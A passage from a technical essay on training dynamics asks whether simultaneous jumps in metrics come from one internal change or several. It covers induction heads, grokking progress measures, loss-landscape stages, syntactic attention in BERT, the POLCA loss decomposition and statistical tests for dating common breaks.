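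Warmup or the data could still have triggered some more complicated change that only deeper models can undergo. Olsson and colleagues' altered attention mechanism, called smeared keys, provides evidence against this. In ordinary attention, each position has a key, a vector that describes what it contains, and the current token has a query, a vector that describes which content the head should attend to. The head scores each position by the dot product of the query and that position's key. In the first layer, a position's key depends only on the token at that position, so the key of "ora" contains no information about the "Vel" before it.

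Smeared keys add that trace directly. For head *h* and position *j*, the new key is

new *k*ⱼ = σ(αₕ) *k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(αₕ)) *k*ⱼ₋₁

Here αₕ is a single number the head learns during training, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The first token in a passage keeps its ordinary key. Suppose σ(αₕ) is 0.3, and the query at the second "Vel" scores 10 against the ordinary key of "Vel" and 0 against everything else. The position of "ora" now scores 7, because 70% of its key comes from the "Vel" before it, while the position of "Vel" itself scores only 3. Attention weights are proportional to *e* raised to the score, so "ora" gets *e*⁴, or about 55, times as much attention as "Vel", which lets a single layer form an induction head.

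Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys, alongside ordinary models trained the same way. With smeared keys, the one-layer model showed a jump that its ordinary counterpart lacked, and the two-layer model jumped earlier than its counterpart. Changing how keys are built was enough to create or move the jump even though the schedule and data were identical within each pair, so the schedule and data alone can't determine when it happens.

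The experiment also addresses Olsson and colleagues' concern that the window might be when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers. A one-layer model can't do this, so that skill can't explain its jump, though it could still contribute in ordinary deeper models. The team also reasoned that if induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might come early in the smeared-key models and the rest at the usual time. They report an earlier improvement and do not mention a second one.

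But smeared keys would also make it easier to learn other mechanisms that need information about the previous token. They let a head respond to any pair of adjacent tokens, so it could, for example, treat "York" differently after "New" than after "old". The experiment therefore narrows the cause to something that depends on information about the previous token, and induction heads are the best-supported candidate. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones.

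Small models trained only on internet books also showed the jump, so a peculiar stretch of the original dataset could not have caused it in both cases. The original dataset also contained books, though, so the two datasets were not entirely different in kind.

None of these controls varied the warmup, so it may still have influenced when induction heads formed, since a higher learning rate speeds up most kinds of learning. One could test this by doubling the length of warmup and seeing whether the jump moves. Even if it moved, the absence of a jump in one-layer models would suggest that warmup affected when an internal change happened and did not itself make the metrics jump together.

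### A steady score behind a steep curve

All the causes so far change the pace or direction of training. A joint jump can also occur when nothing inside the network speeds up. Suppose an attention head chooses among 512 positions. The right one has a score of *z*, and the other 511 have scores of 0. The softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, gives the right position

weight = *e*^*z* / (*e*^*z* + 511)

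Now let *z* grow at a constant rate during training. The table shows the weight and two versions of the loss. In the first, the head is the model's only way to predict the token, so the loss is −ln(weight). In the second, the model also has an older method that gives the right token a probability of 0.05, and it uses that method for the share of attention that misses the right position.

| Score *z* | Weight on the right position | Loss, head only | Loss, with the older method |
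|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 6.24 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 4.25 | 2.76 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 2.34 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 1.49 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The weight climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 between *z* = 4.0 and *z* = 8.4. On a graph of attention, the head would seem to do almost nothing and then switch on. But the loss of the head-only model has already fallen from 6.2 to 2.3 by the time the weight reaches 0.1, because the loss depends on the logarithm of the weight, which changes a lot even while the weight is small.

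The two curves are still linked, because the slope of the attention weight *w*, which is *w*(1 − *w*), is also the rate at which the slope of the loss changes. The loss therefore bends most sharply where the attention weight rises fastest, at *z* = 6.2. Someone looking for simultaneous changes would find one, even though *z* changes at a constant rate. But the loss in this version only flattens, without a bump like the one in the induction-head study.

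In the version with the older method, the loss does have a bump. It falls by about 0.1 per unit of *z* at first, by 0.6 between *z* = 4 and *z* = 6, and by less than 0.1 after *z* = 8. The head's contribution is hardly noticeable until it is comparable to what the model could already do, and then it quickly dominates. A steadily growing score can thus produce a jump in attention and a bump in the loss at nearly the same time. The usual remedy of choosing continuous metrics doesn't help, because the researcher imposed no threshold on either metric.

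Unlike a steep scoring rule, which changes only what researchers see, the softmax is part of the network, so its steepness changes what the network does. In the example, the attention head really does replace the older method, so the jump is not quite a false alarm. Whether it counts as reorganization depends on how long the takeover lasts. The climb from 0.1 to 0.9 requires *z* to rise by 4.4 units, whatever the number of positions. If *z* gains 10 units at a constant rate over the whole run, the takeover lasts 44% of training, which is not a short part of it. To fit the takeover into 20% of the run, as in the small models of 2022, *z* would have to gain 22 units at a constant rate, so it may be more plausible that *z* grows faster for a while.

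A simple way to check whether the score itself jumped is to plot it, or to plot ln(*w*/(1 − *w*)), which in this example equals *z* minus a constant. A straight line through the window would mean that the softmax produced the jump. Researchers should plot each head and each test sequence separately before averaging, because an average of curves that change steeply at different points in training would look gradual.

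The other way is to change the length of the test sequences. The weight reaches one half when *z* equals the logarithm of the number of competing positions, which is 4.6 for 100 tokens, 6.2 for 512 and 9.0 for 8,192. If *z* rose steadily from 0 to 10 over 10,000 steps, the head would seem to switch on at about step 4,600, 6,200 or 9,000, depending only on the sequence length. If *z* jumped from near 0 to above 10 within a few steps, the head would seem to switch on at almost the same step in all three tests.

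### Grokking and measures that moved first

Grokking is an example of a slow internal change producing a sudden improvement. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). They used 30% of the possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. Every update used the entire training set, so neither the order of the data nor noise from small batches could have made the metrics jump together.

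The team worked out the method that the finished network uses. It places each number at an angle on a circle, adds the angles, and scores every possible answer *c* by

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

This equals 1 when *c* is correct. The network adds the scores for five values of *k*, called key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would not be reliable, because an answer wrong by 8 still scores 0.998 when *k* is 14. But the same answer scores −0.99 when *k* is 35, so adding the scores rules it out.

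Nanda and colleagues then applied two progress measures, metrics that improve smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour, to earlier checkpoints. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the idea to 2022 work by Barak and colleagues on a different artificial task. The first measure, restricted loss, is computed using only the parts of the output that use the key frequencies, so it measures how well the general method would do alone. The second, excluded loss, is computed on the training examples with those parts removed, so it measures how much the network still relies on memorization.

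| Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Continues to fall | Drops suddenly |

Excluded loss rose during the middle phase, which shows that the network was increasingly using the general method on the training examples, while the remains of the memorized solution still disrupted predictions on new ones. A threshold in accuracy can't fully explain the jumps, because the loss also dropped suddenly and has no such threshold.

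But some continuous metrics changed sharply only in the last phase. The sum of the squared weights declined smoothly in the middle phase and then dropped sharply in the last one. The sparsity of the weights, or how far they are concentrated on a few frequencies, also rose sharply in the last phase. Test loss, weight size and sparsity therefore jumped together, and the change inside the network was real. The common cause of the three jumps was the removal of the memorized solution. They did not mark when the general method formed, since it had already been developing for up to 8,000 epochs.

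According to Nanda and colleagues, weight decay drove this removal because the general method achieves a low loss with smaller weights. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without weight decay or another form of regularization, it did not happen. Weight decay thus helped determine when several metrics would jump, but it stayed constant throughout training, so comparing the jump with a list of scheduled changes would not have identified it.

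Later work supports this account. Barez and colleagues report that Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a competition between two solutions that differ in how efficiently they use the weights. They used this explanation to predict that a network can lose the general solution after learning it if training continues on too little data, and then observed this happening. Liu and colleagues (2023) produced or prevented grokking by changing the size of the initial weights, and also found it in tasks beyond arithmetic.

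A practical drawback of progress measures is that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism. Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to keep because they had already studied the final network, and they had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come. Someone watching the same run at epoch 5,000 would have seen a flat test loss and not known which frequencies to isolate.

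## One structural change or several at about the same time

Once researchers have ruled out the schedule, the data and a single slowly growing score as explanations for simultaneous jumps, they still don't know how many changes occurred in the network. One new mechanism may have affected every metric, or one enabling change may have allowed several mechanisms to form. Several mechanisms may also have formed in quick sequence, each depending on the one before, or unrelated mechanisms may have happened to form at about the same time. Barez and colleagues report that induction heads and heads that follow grammatical relations can specialize within the same stretch of training, which makes the last possibility more plausible.

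These possibilities predict different results, especially when researchers interfere with one of the mechanisms:

| Possibility | Timing | Effect of removing one mechanism from a trained network | Effect of preventing one mechanism from forming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism with many effects | Metrics move together, except where a threshold delays one | All the metrics move back | None of the metrics jumps |
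| One enabling change | Every jump follows the enabling change, in no fixed order | Only that mechanism's metrics move back | The other jumps still happen |
| A quick sequence | Jumps come in the same order in every run | Later mechanisms may fail if they still use the missing one | Later jumps don't happen, but earlier ones do |
| Unrelated changes | Gaps between jumps vary when settings change | Only that mechanism's metrics move back | The other jumps happen on time |

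Timing alone rarely shows whether simultaneous jumps come from one structural change or several. Repeating a run with new random seeds may not separate unrelated changes, because each may need about the same number of steps every time. A better test is to slow down one mechanism but not the other, then see whether both jumps come later.

### Learning to combine layers

Olsson and colleagues suggested an enabling change when they wrote that the window might be when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers, which researchers call composition. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running vector at each position, so a later head can use what an earlier head has written there.

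The loss curves are consistent with this idea, but they aren't evidence for it over the alternative. In the small models, the loss of deeper models seems to first separate from that of a one-layer model at the joint jump, so the extra layers made little visible difference until then. We would expect the same if the only new mechanism were an induction head, since that also needs two layers.

Removing heads is a better test, because if composition had enabled several important mechanisms, the others should keep working without the induction heads. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. In-context learning in these models has to be the sum of the heads' contributions, so other mechanisms contributed little. Results from models with MLP layers are harder to interpret because the attention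 and MLP layers can interact.

The evidence from small models also has a gap, because the in-context learning score rises only if a mechanism helps more at the 500th token than at the 50th. A mechanism that used two layers to improve both predictions equally would lower the loss but leave the score unchanged. One could look for such a mechanism by averaging the loss only over tokens whose preceding token is new to the passage, since an induction head has nothing to match there. If this average still had a bump, something other than induction heads probably formed during the same period of training.

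### Stages set by the geometry of the loss

Another way to test the composition idea is to find when composition began. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters. They divided its training into stages using only the local learning coefficient λ, the complexity measure also used in the work on linear regression.

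The coefficient describes how fast the set of good weights shrinks as the standard for a good loss gets stricter. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is

volume ∝ ε^λ

In a network with a single weight *w* and a loss of *w*², the weights with a loss below ε span an interval of width 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the interval a hundredfold for *w*² but only tenfold for *w*⁴. A low λ means that the weights can move quite far without raising the loss much.

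To estimate λ at a checkpoint, Hoogland and colleagues let the weights wander randomly nearby, with a pull back toward the checkpoint, and measured how much the loss rose on average. They smoothed the curve of these estimates and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. Wherever the slope came close to zero, they placed a boundary. This gave five stages:

| Training steps | What else changed |
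|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predictions came close to those of a table of bigrams, which uses only the current token |
| 900 to 6,500 | The model began to use token positions and learned common phrases of three and four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Two first-layer heads attended more to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Those heads strengthened further, prefix matching rose in two second-layer heads, and in-context learning improved |
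| After 17,000 | The team found no significant change |

The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to compose between steps 900 and 6,500, before either the prefix-matching score or in-context learning jumped. In this model, at least, composition between layers looks like an early step in a sequence, although it may have kept improving until the induction heads formed.

It is less clear how much the agreement between the stages and the other metrics proves. The stages cover the whole run, so any change must fall within one of them. Agreement is stronger evidence when a metric changes direction at a boundary, as when the mismatch between the model's predictions and the bigram table reached its minimum at around step 900. Hoogland and colleagues also looked for changes to match each stage, which makes some matches likely. Their method does have support, since similar stages appeared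 in independent runs and finding the boundaries did not require knowing about induction heads in advance. They did not show that the changes in geometry caused the other changes. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have so far matched such stages to known events only after training, and have not predicted a change before it happened.

A stage can also contain more than one change, as the one from step 900 to step 6,500 did, so the number of stages is not a reliable count of mechanisms. Hoogland and colleagues trained a second transformer on linear regression, and it acquired in-context learning during a stage that ran from step 1,000 to step 40,000. Near the end of that stage, several heads also settled into attention patterns that didn't depend on the input, and the vectors representing tokens and positions collapsed into fewer dimensions.

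### Parts that need each other

In Hoogland and colleagues' model, attention to the previous token rose before prefix matching did. But parts of a mechanism can also develop together, and Singh and colleagues used image-labelling experiments to explain why. They divided the induction circuit into five computations. The first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies information about it forward. The second-layer head reads its inputs from the right parts of the running vector, matches the query to the right key, and copies the label to the output.

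Clamping fixes some of a circuit's computations in their finished form by replacing the relevant activations at every training step with the ones a finished circuit would produce. This is more informative than removing a head after training because it shows how the development of one part depends on the others.

| Clamped from the start | Loss curve |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
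| Attention to the previous token | Similar plateau and drop |
| Both first-layer computations | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Everything except copying | Smooth decline, with no plateau |
| The first layer and copying, leaving only matching | Closer to a smooth decline |

These results separate three sub-circuits (the first layer, matching and copying). The finding about copying was surprising because researchers had mostly assumed that copying was easy and had focused on matching to explain the jump.

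A toy model explains the plateau. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be numbers that describe how well each sub-circuit works, and suppose that the network succeeds only when their product is 1. Singh and colleagues used vectors, but single numbers are enough to see the effect:

loss = ½(1 − *abc*)²

speed of *a* = *bc*(1 − *abc*)

Each part improves at a speed set by the product of the other two. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, *a* learns at one-hundredth of the speed it would have if they were finished. Starting every unfinished part at 0.1 gives these times for the product to reach various levels:

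| Parts left to learn | Product reaches 0.1 | Product reaches 0.5 | Product reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Two | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Three | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.0 |

With three parts to learn, the product of the three stays below 0.1 for 80% of the time, then climbs to 0.9 in the remaining 20%. The parts accelerate together, each taking 8 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 0.46 and only 2 more to reach 0.97. Separate metrics for the first layer, matching and copying could so all jump along with the loss, even though no single part started the process.

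This is best counted as one reorganization with three parts, because only one new method takes over the output. The parts are connected, rather than unrelated changes that happen to overlap, because slowing one delays the whole jump, as extra image classes did in these experiments.

The results of Singh and colleagues also correct the explanation by Barez and colleagues, who attribute the sharp transition to many heads developing gradually. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one working head in the second layer, the loss still dropped suddenly, at a time that depended on which head they had kept. The jump therefore did not require many heads, and the components that developed smoothly were the sub-circuits inside a head's pathway.

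The image task may exaggerate how closely together the circuit's parts develop. Its labels are random, so attending to the previous token is useless until the rest of the circuit works. In ordinary text, the previous token helps predict common phrases even without an induction head, which probably explains why previous-token attention could rise early in Hoogland and colleagues' language model. Parts tend to develop together if they are useful only in combination, but can otherwise develop in sequence.

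### Syntax first, grammar later

The clearest sequence comes from Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They trained BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, with three different seeds. In every run, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Warmup had ended at step 10,000, so its end can't explain the drop.

The drop consisted of two consecutive changes. At its start, some attention heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The team measured this by using the attention weights to guess which words were linked and comparing the guesses with expert annotations of newspaper text. The accuracy of these guesses soon levelled off, but the loss kept falling. In the later part of the drop, the model abruptly improved on BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs that differ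 in one grammatical detail. The model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

The researchers located each change at the step *t* where the slope of a metric *f* increased most:

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

The structure onset is the turn in syntactic attention, and the capabilities onset is the turn in BLiMP accuracy. The model's intrinsic dimension, a measure of complexity that is roughly the number of independent directions its representations occupy, fell just before the structure onset, rose between the two onsets and declined afterwards. A single change would not obviously produce these reversals.

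The lag could be an effect of scoring. BLiMP accuracy has a threshold for each pair of sentences, so it could rise late even if a single mechanism improved throughout. Chen and colleagues report that both changes also appear in continuous metrics, so scoring is unlikely to have created them, though it could have lengthened the gap. But the attention score had already levelled off when grammar improved, and a threshold can't easily explain a late response to something that has stopped growing. Other parts of the network probably had to learn to use the information from the syntactic heads.

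The order of events doesn't prove that grammar depended on syntactic attention. To test this, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

In this formula λ is only the strength of the added term. A positive value penalizes syntactic attention, and a negative value rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps:

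| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the penalty lasted throughout training, neither onset clearly appeared, which supports the idea that the later change needs the earlier one. But Chen and colleagues' claim that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar needs some qualification. Chance accuracy on BLiMP is 0.50, so the penalized model kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over chance. Chen and colleagues also say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these capabilities. The penalty may also have harmed the model directly by discouraging attention heads from attending to the words most useful for prediction. Rewarding syntactic attention increased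 it but left BLiMP accuracy unchanged. With the reward, the capabilities onset came before the attention score levelled off, so syntactic attention may only need to pass a certain level.

The experiment also revealed a change that was not visible in the ordinary run. With syntactic attention penalized, the loss turned sharply at around step 6,000, much earlier than usual. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an alternative strategy that normally competes with syntactic attention. If they lifted the penalty after the alternative had taken hold, syntactic attention never rose abruptly. Mechanisms can therefore block each other as well as build on each other, and a single joint jump may give no sign that a competing strategy was suppressed.

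This case is one reason why Barez and colleagues caution that internal and behavioural changes need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt. They also cite Zucchet and colleagues, who found that the attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau and that performance improved rapidly afterwards. One mechanism can produce jumps at different times if its effect on the output lags behind its formation, so a gap between jumps doesn't prove that there were two mechanisms. Jumps that coincide exactly could also come from more than one mechanism.

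### Several circuits in turn

When structural changes happen in sequence, an early mechanism may also be temporary. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, found temporary mechanisms in a task that a model can't solve by copying. The model has to work out the task from examples and apply it to a new item. Given "France, Paris, Spain, Madrid, Japan", it should answer "Tokyo", but if the examples had paired countries with currencies, it should answer "yen".

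The researchers replaced the words with artificial items and labels. Three tasks each assigned the labels differently, and every sequence contained four examples followed by a query. They trained a small transformer with two attention layers and a constant learning rate. Accuracy rose in three jumps, and each level had its own circuit:

| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer | Information used |
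|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40% | Query attends to itself | Query attends to itself | The query only |
| About 75% | Query attends to the example labels | Query attends to itself | The query and the labels |
| 100% | Each label attends to its item | Query attends to the combined pairs | The query and the full examples |

The 30 to 40% is about what a model would get by picking at random from the three possible answers for each item. The middle circuit reads the labels without matching them to items, and a simpler version of the setup shows why this helps. It has two tasks and eight items, every item has its own label, and the examples never include the queried item. Two answers are possible. If one of them appears among the example labels, it belongs to another item and must be wrong. With four examples, this happens four times in seven, so accuracy rises from 50% to about 79%.

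Minegishi and colleagues tracked the circuits with three attention statistics: attention from the query to itself, attention from the query to the labels, and attention within each example pair. The statistics changed cleanly at the boundaries between phases. The team had placed a boundary wherever accuracy rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in 100 steps, so the attention statistics could have changed at other times.

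The pattern would be hard to explain with a single mechanism. In the first layer, attention from the query to itself rose, then fell as attention to the labels replaced it. A mechanism that was only getting stronger would not normally cause that reversal. Within the final jump, however, both layers changed together, much like the mutually dependent parts of an induction circuit. A run can therefore go through a sequence of changes and still include jumps in which several parts form at once.

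Someone with only a few checkpoints might have seen a single large change. With more attention heads in each layer, different heads specialized in different circuits in parallel, and accuracy rose more smoothly. The phases were no longer obvious, although the attention statistics still changed abruptly. A smooth curve in a larger model may therefore hide several overlapping internal changes.

### Splitting the loss

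If averaging loss across tokens can merge several changes, one remedy is to cluster the tokens by the shape of their individual loss curves. Separate clusters whose loss shifts in the same training window would suggest separate changes.

This approach fails when one token depends on several skills. In 457 + 268, the hundreds digit of the answer is 7, because 4 + 2 = 6 and the tens column carries 1. A model has to learn to add the hundreds and to handle the carry. The token's loss might fall once for each skill, and its loss curve could then look more like the curves of other hundreds digits than the curves of other tokens with carries.

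Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore also split each token's loss by the direction in which the weights moved. Their method, called POLCA, works as follows:

1. At intervals during training, find the direction in weight space along which the loss is most sharply curved. Keep each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones, and discard directions along which the average loss rose overall.
2. For each token and direction, estimate how much of the change in loss came from movement along that direction:

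   change ≈ slope × movement + ½ × curvature × movement²

3. Add up these changes over training, which gives every token one curve per direction. Drop the tokens whose loss rose along that direction.
4. Cluster the remaining curves separately for each direction, leaving outliers unassigned.

If a token's loss has a slope of −2 and a curvature of 4 along a direction, and the weights move 0.1 in that direction, the loss changes by −0.2 + 0.02 = −0.18. A token can belong to different clusters along different directions, so its loss can reflect several skills.

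For the addition task, the team used a three-layer model with 9 million parameters. They followed 5,000 answer tokens, measured them every 20 steps and used up to 50 directions. The table compares POLCA with clustering the losses directly and with an older method that splits the loss by individual weights:

| What the researchers clustered | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Share of clusters with a late break |
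|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 0.514 | 0 |
| Change in loss on each token | 0.524 | 0 |
| Loss split by individual weight | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| Loss split by POLCA directions | 0.973 | 0.355 |

If the digits are random, close to half of all additions carry into the hundreds column. A cluster containing only hundreds digits would be about 50% carries, so direct clustering had not separated carries at all. POLCA clearly did better, but 0.973 overstates how much better, because it is the highest value in any cluster, and clustering each direction separately gives many more chances to find a pure one. A fairer figure may be the 0.90 for a carry cluster along the second direction, which is still far above one half.

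A cluster has a late break if its curves turned most sharply, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss had flattened. Kangaslahti and colleagues call these hidden breakthroughs and locate them with the slope formula that Chen and colleagues used. The formula always picks out some step, even on a curve that bends only gently. As printed, it also marks the end of a drop in a loss curve rather than the start. The 35.5% is therefore better read as the share of clusters with late activity than as a count of sudden changes. The plotted curves do show some abrupt drops that are not visible in the overall loss.

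The team then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Clustering the ordinary losses showed sudden changes only very early in training. When they used POLCA, 22 of the 26 directions they kept had at least one cluster that they could describe by one or two parts of speech. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on appositives, such as "a doctor" in "my brother, a doctor, called", moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases in lists. Opposite changes like these could easily cancel out in an average. The labels are less certain than those for arithmetic, because the researchers refined them by hand after looking at typical examples.

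The same approach could test whether the induction-head window contains several changes. If induction heads were the only new mechanism, the tokens that improved should mostly be ones that copying helps. A distinct cluster of improved tokens without any earlier match would point to a second mechanism. But the number of clusters need not equal the number of mechanisms, because one direction can mix several concepts, as Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge, and one mechanism can form through movement along several directions. Researchers would still have to prevent a suspected mechanism from forming and see which clusters stopped improving.

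Splitting the loss also requires frequent checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues used checkpoints 20 steps apart and warn that this may not be feasible for larger models. The small models in the induction-head study may have enough checkpoints, but the full-scale models have far too few.

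## Dating the jumps and testing for a shared date

Frequent checkpoints also matter for establishing that two jumps coincided. To show this, a researcher has to date each jump, estimate the error in each date, and compare the dates. Olsson and colleagues dated only the in-context learning score and compared the other signals with it by eye.

### How a jump gets a date

Researchers can date a jump at the step where the curve is steepest or at the half-rise, where the curve is halfway between its old and new levels. They can also use a change-point fit, which estimates the step where the curve departs from its earlier trend. Aoyama and colleagues fitted three connected straight lines to each model's prefix-matching curve, for the early plateau, the rise and the late plateau, and took the joint between the first two lines as the emergence point. Earlier studies had used the steepest slope or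 the first checkpoint above a set threshold.

These rules agree only if the curves have the same shape. Suppose metric A follows an S-curve centred on step 1,500, and metric B stays flat until step 1,300 and then levels off slowly:

A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*t* − 1500)/100))

B = 1 − e^(−(*t* − 1300)/600)

| Dating rule | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the rise, from fitted lines | about 1,250 | about 1,250 |
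| Steepest slope | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| Half-rise | 1,500 | 1,716 |
| 90% of the rise | 1,720 | 2,682 |

The two metrics jump together under the first rule, A jumps later under the second, and B jumps later under the other two. Someone who chose the rule after seeing the curves could therefore report any of these results. The start of the rise seems the best date for testing whether one event set off several changes, because the later dates also depend on how fast each metric responds, but it is the hardest date to see in a noisy curve.

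A threshold rule also makes a slow rise look like a late one. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training passages that contained repeated word pairs. More repetition made the prefix-matching score climb more steeply but did not significantly move the emergence point. A threshold rule would have dated the steeper curves earlier. The threshold also has to be above chance, which depends on context length. In a four-token context, attention spread at random gives each token about a quarter of the weight, and the team calculated that a score had to exceed 0.72 to count as better than random. For 16-token contexts, 0.16 was enough.

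A date also needs an interval. For a metric that shifts from one level to another, a researcher can try every checkpoint as the date, fit a level on each side and record the squared error. The date with the smallest error is the estimate, and the dates that fit almost as well form the interval. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the shift has size δ, the width of the interval, counted in checkpoints, is roughly proportional to

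σ² / δ²

Halving the size of the jump makes the interval four times as wide. The length of the run does not appear in the formula, because checkpoints far from the jump provide little information about where it happened.

In *Testing For and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series*, Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock (1998) derived confidence intervals for the date of a shared break and applied them to economic data, such as the growth of consumption, investment and output in the United States. The interval narrows as more series share the break, but not as the series get longer. For *k* metrics with equal jumps of size δ and independent noise of variance σ², the width is proportional to σ²/(*k*δ²), so four metrics give an interval a quarter as wide as one metric does. The gain is smaller if the metrics share some of their noise, because the effective number of metrics is then smaller than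 the number of curves.

This precision depends on the assumption that the metrics share a date. If they don't, the method still returns one date, possibly with a narrow interval, so a narrow joint interval is not evidence that the jumps coincided.

### How checkpoints and plots create agreement

Jumps in the full-scale models of the induction-head study can be dated only coarsely. Each model had about 15 checkpoints, mostly at doubling intervals, including three at about 1.07, 2.15 and 4.3 billion tokens. If attention changed at 1.1 billion tokens and the loss at 1.9 billion, both changes would first appear at the 2.15-billion-token checkpoint and seem simultaneous, despite being 800 million tokens apart. Changes at 2.1 and 2.2 billion tokens would first appear at different checkpoints, although they are only 100 million tokens apart.

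The window that Olsson and colleagues highlight, from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, spans one doubling. Only one checkpoint of a full-scale model with a constant batch size falls inside it, at about 4.3 billion tokens. A change that first appears at that checkpoint could have happened at any time after 2.15 billion tokens, including before the window.

Fifteen checkpoints have 14 gaps between them. If two unrelated changes were equally likely to fall in any gap, they would fall in the same one 7% of the time. That would rise to 20% if both had to fall in the first five gaps because models learn so much early on. The four signals amount to roughly two independent ones, so even if all four jumped in the same gap in a single full-scale model, the result could not be significant at the usual 5% level.

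Public models have similar limits. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only available family with checkpoints early enough to study induction heads. The first trained checkpoint of OLMo, another open family, comes after 4 billion tokens, by which point the heads have probably formed. Researchers may also skip checkpoints to save computation. Van der Wal and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy at steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000, then every 10,000 steps. In those curves, a jump at step 4,000 would look the same as one at step 12,000.

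Smoothing makes jumps even harder to date. An average over the last ten checkpoints reaches the middle of a sudden jump about five checkpoints late, so smoothing only one of two metrics can create a lag between them or hide a real one. Smoothing also makes noise look more like a series of real shifts, because neighbouring values in a ten-point average of independent noise have a correlation of 0.9.

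Averaging over seeds can make unrelated jumps look simultaneous. Suppose metric A jumps at steps 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 in three runs, and metric B jumps at steps 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 in the same runs. If the jumps are the same size, the two average curves are identical, but in two of the three runs the jumps were 2,000 steps apart. Researchers should date the jumps in each run separately, then report the mean and spread of the lags.

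A logarithmic axis can make steady learning look like a jump. Take a metric that follows 1 − e^(−*t*/τ), which improves fastest at the very start and then slows down. Its slope on a logarithmic axis is

(*t*/τ) × e^(−*t*/τ)

This slope is near zero at first, peaks at *t* = τ and then falls, so the curve looks like an S. Several metrics with a similar τ would seem to jump together. Hong and Hong avoided this problem by looking for transitions on a linear axis, which is a strength of their study.

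A linear axis has the opposite fault, because it squeezes early events together. Olsson and colleagues place the window 1 to 2% of the way through training for large models, which implies a run of about 250 billion tokens. On a linear plot 10 centimetres wide, events at 1.1 and 1.9 billion tokens would be a third of a millimetre apart.

### One date against several

A direct test compares how well the data fit a shared date and separate dates. Much of the statistical work on breaks assumes a shared date from the outset. *Common breaks in means and in variances for panel data* (2010), for example, deals with many series that all change at one unknown point, as economies might after an oil price shock. Oka and Perron (2017), in *Testing for Common Breaks in a Multiple Equations System*, wrote that they knew of no earlier test of this assumption, and proposed one. It fits the series twice, first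 with one date for all of them and then with a date for each, and calculates

statistic = 2 × (log-likelihood with separate dates − log-likelihood with one date)

For independent, normally distributed noise of known size σ, the statistic equals the extra squared error from forcing a single date, divided by σ². Suppose two metrics each jump by 4σ, three checkpoints apart. Any single date between them puts three checkpoints in total on the wrong side of a jump. Each adds about 16σ² to the squared error, so the statistic is about 48. If both jumps fall between the same two checkpoints, a single date fits as well as two and the statistic is close to zero, whatever the real lag.

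The statistic doesn't follow a standard distribution, so Oka and Perron simulate the values it would take if the dates were shared. Their framework suits training curves because it allows for noise that is non-normal and correlated from one observation to the next. But it excludes trends made of connected line segments, which Aoyama and colleagues fitted, so anyone who dates jumps by the joints between segments would need another test or their own simulations.

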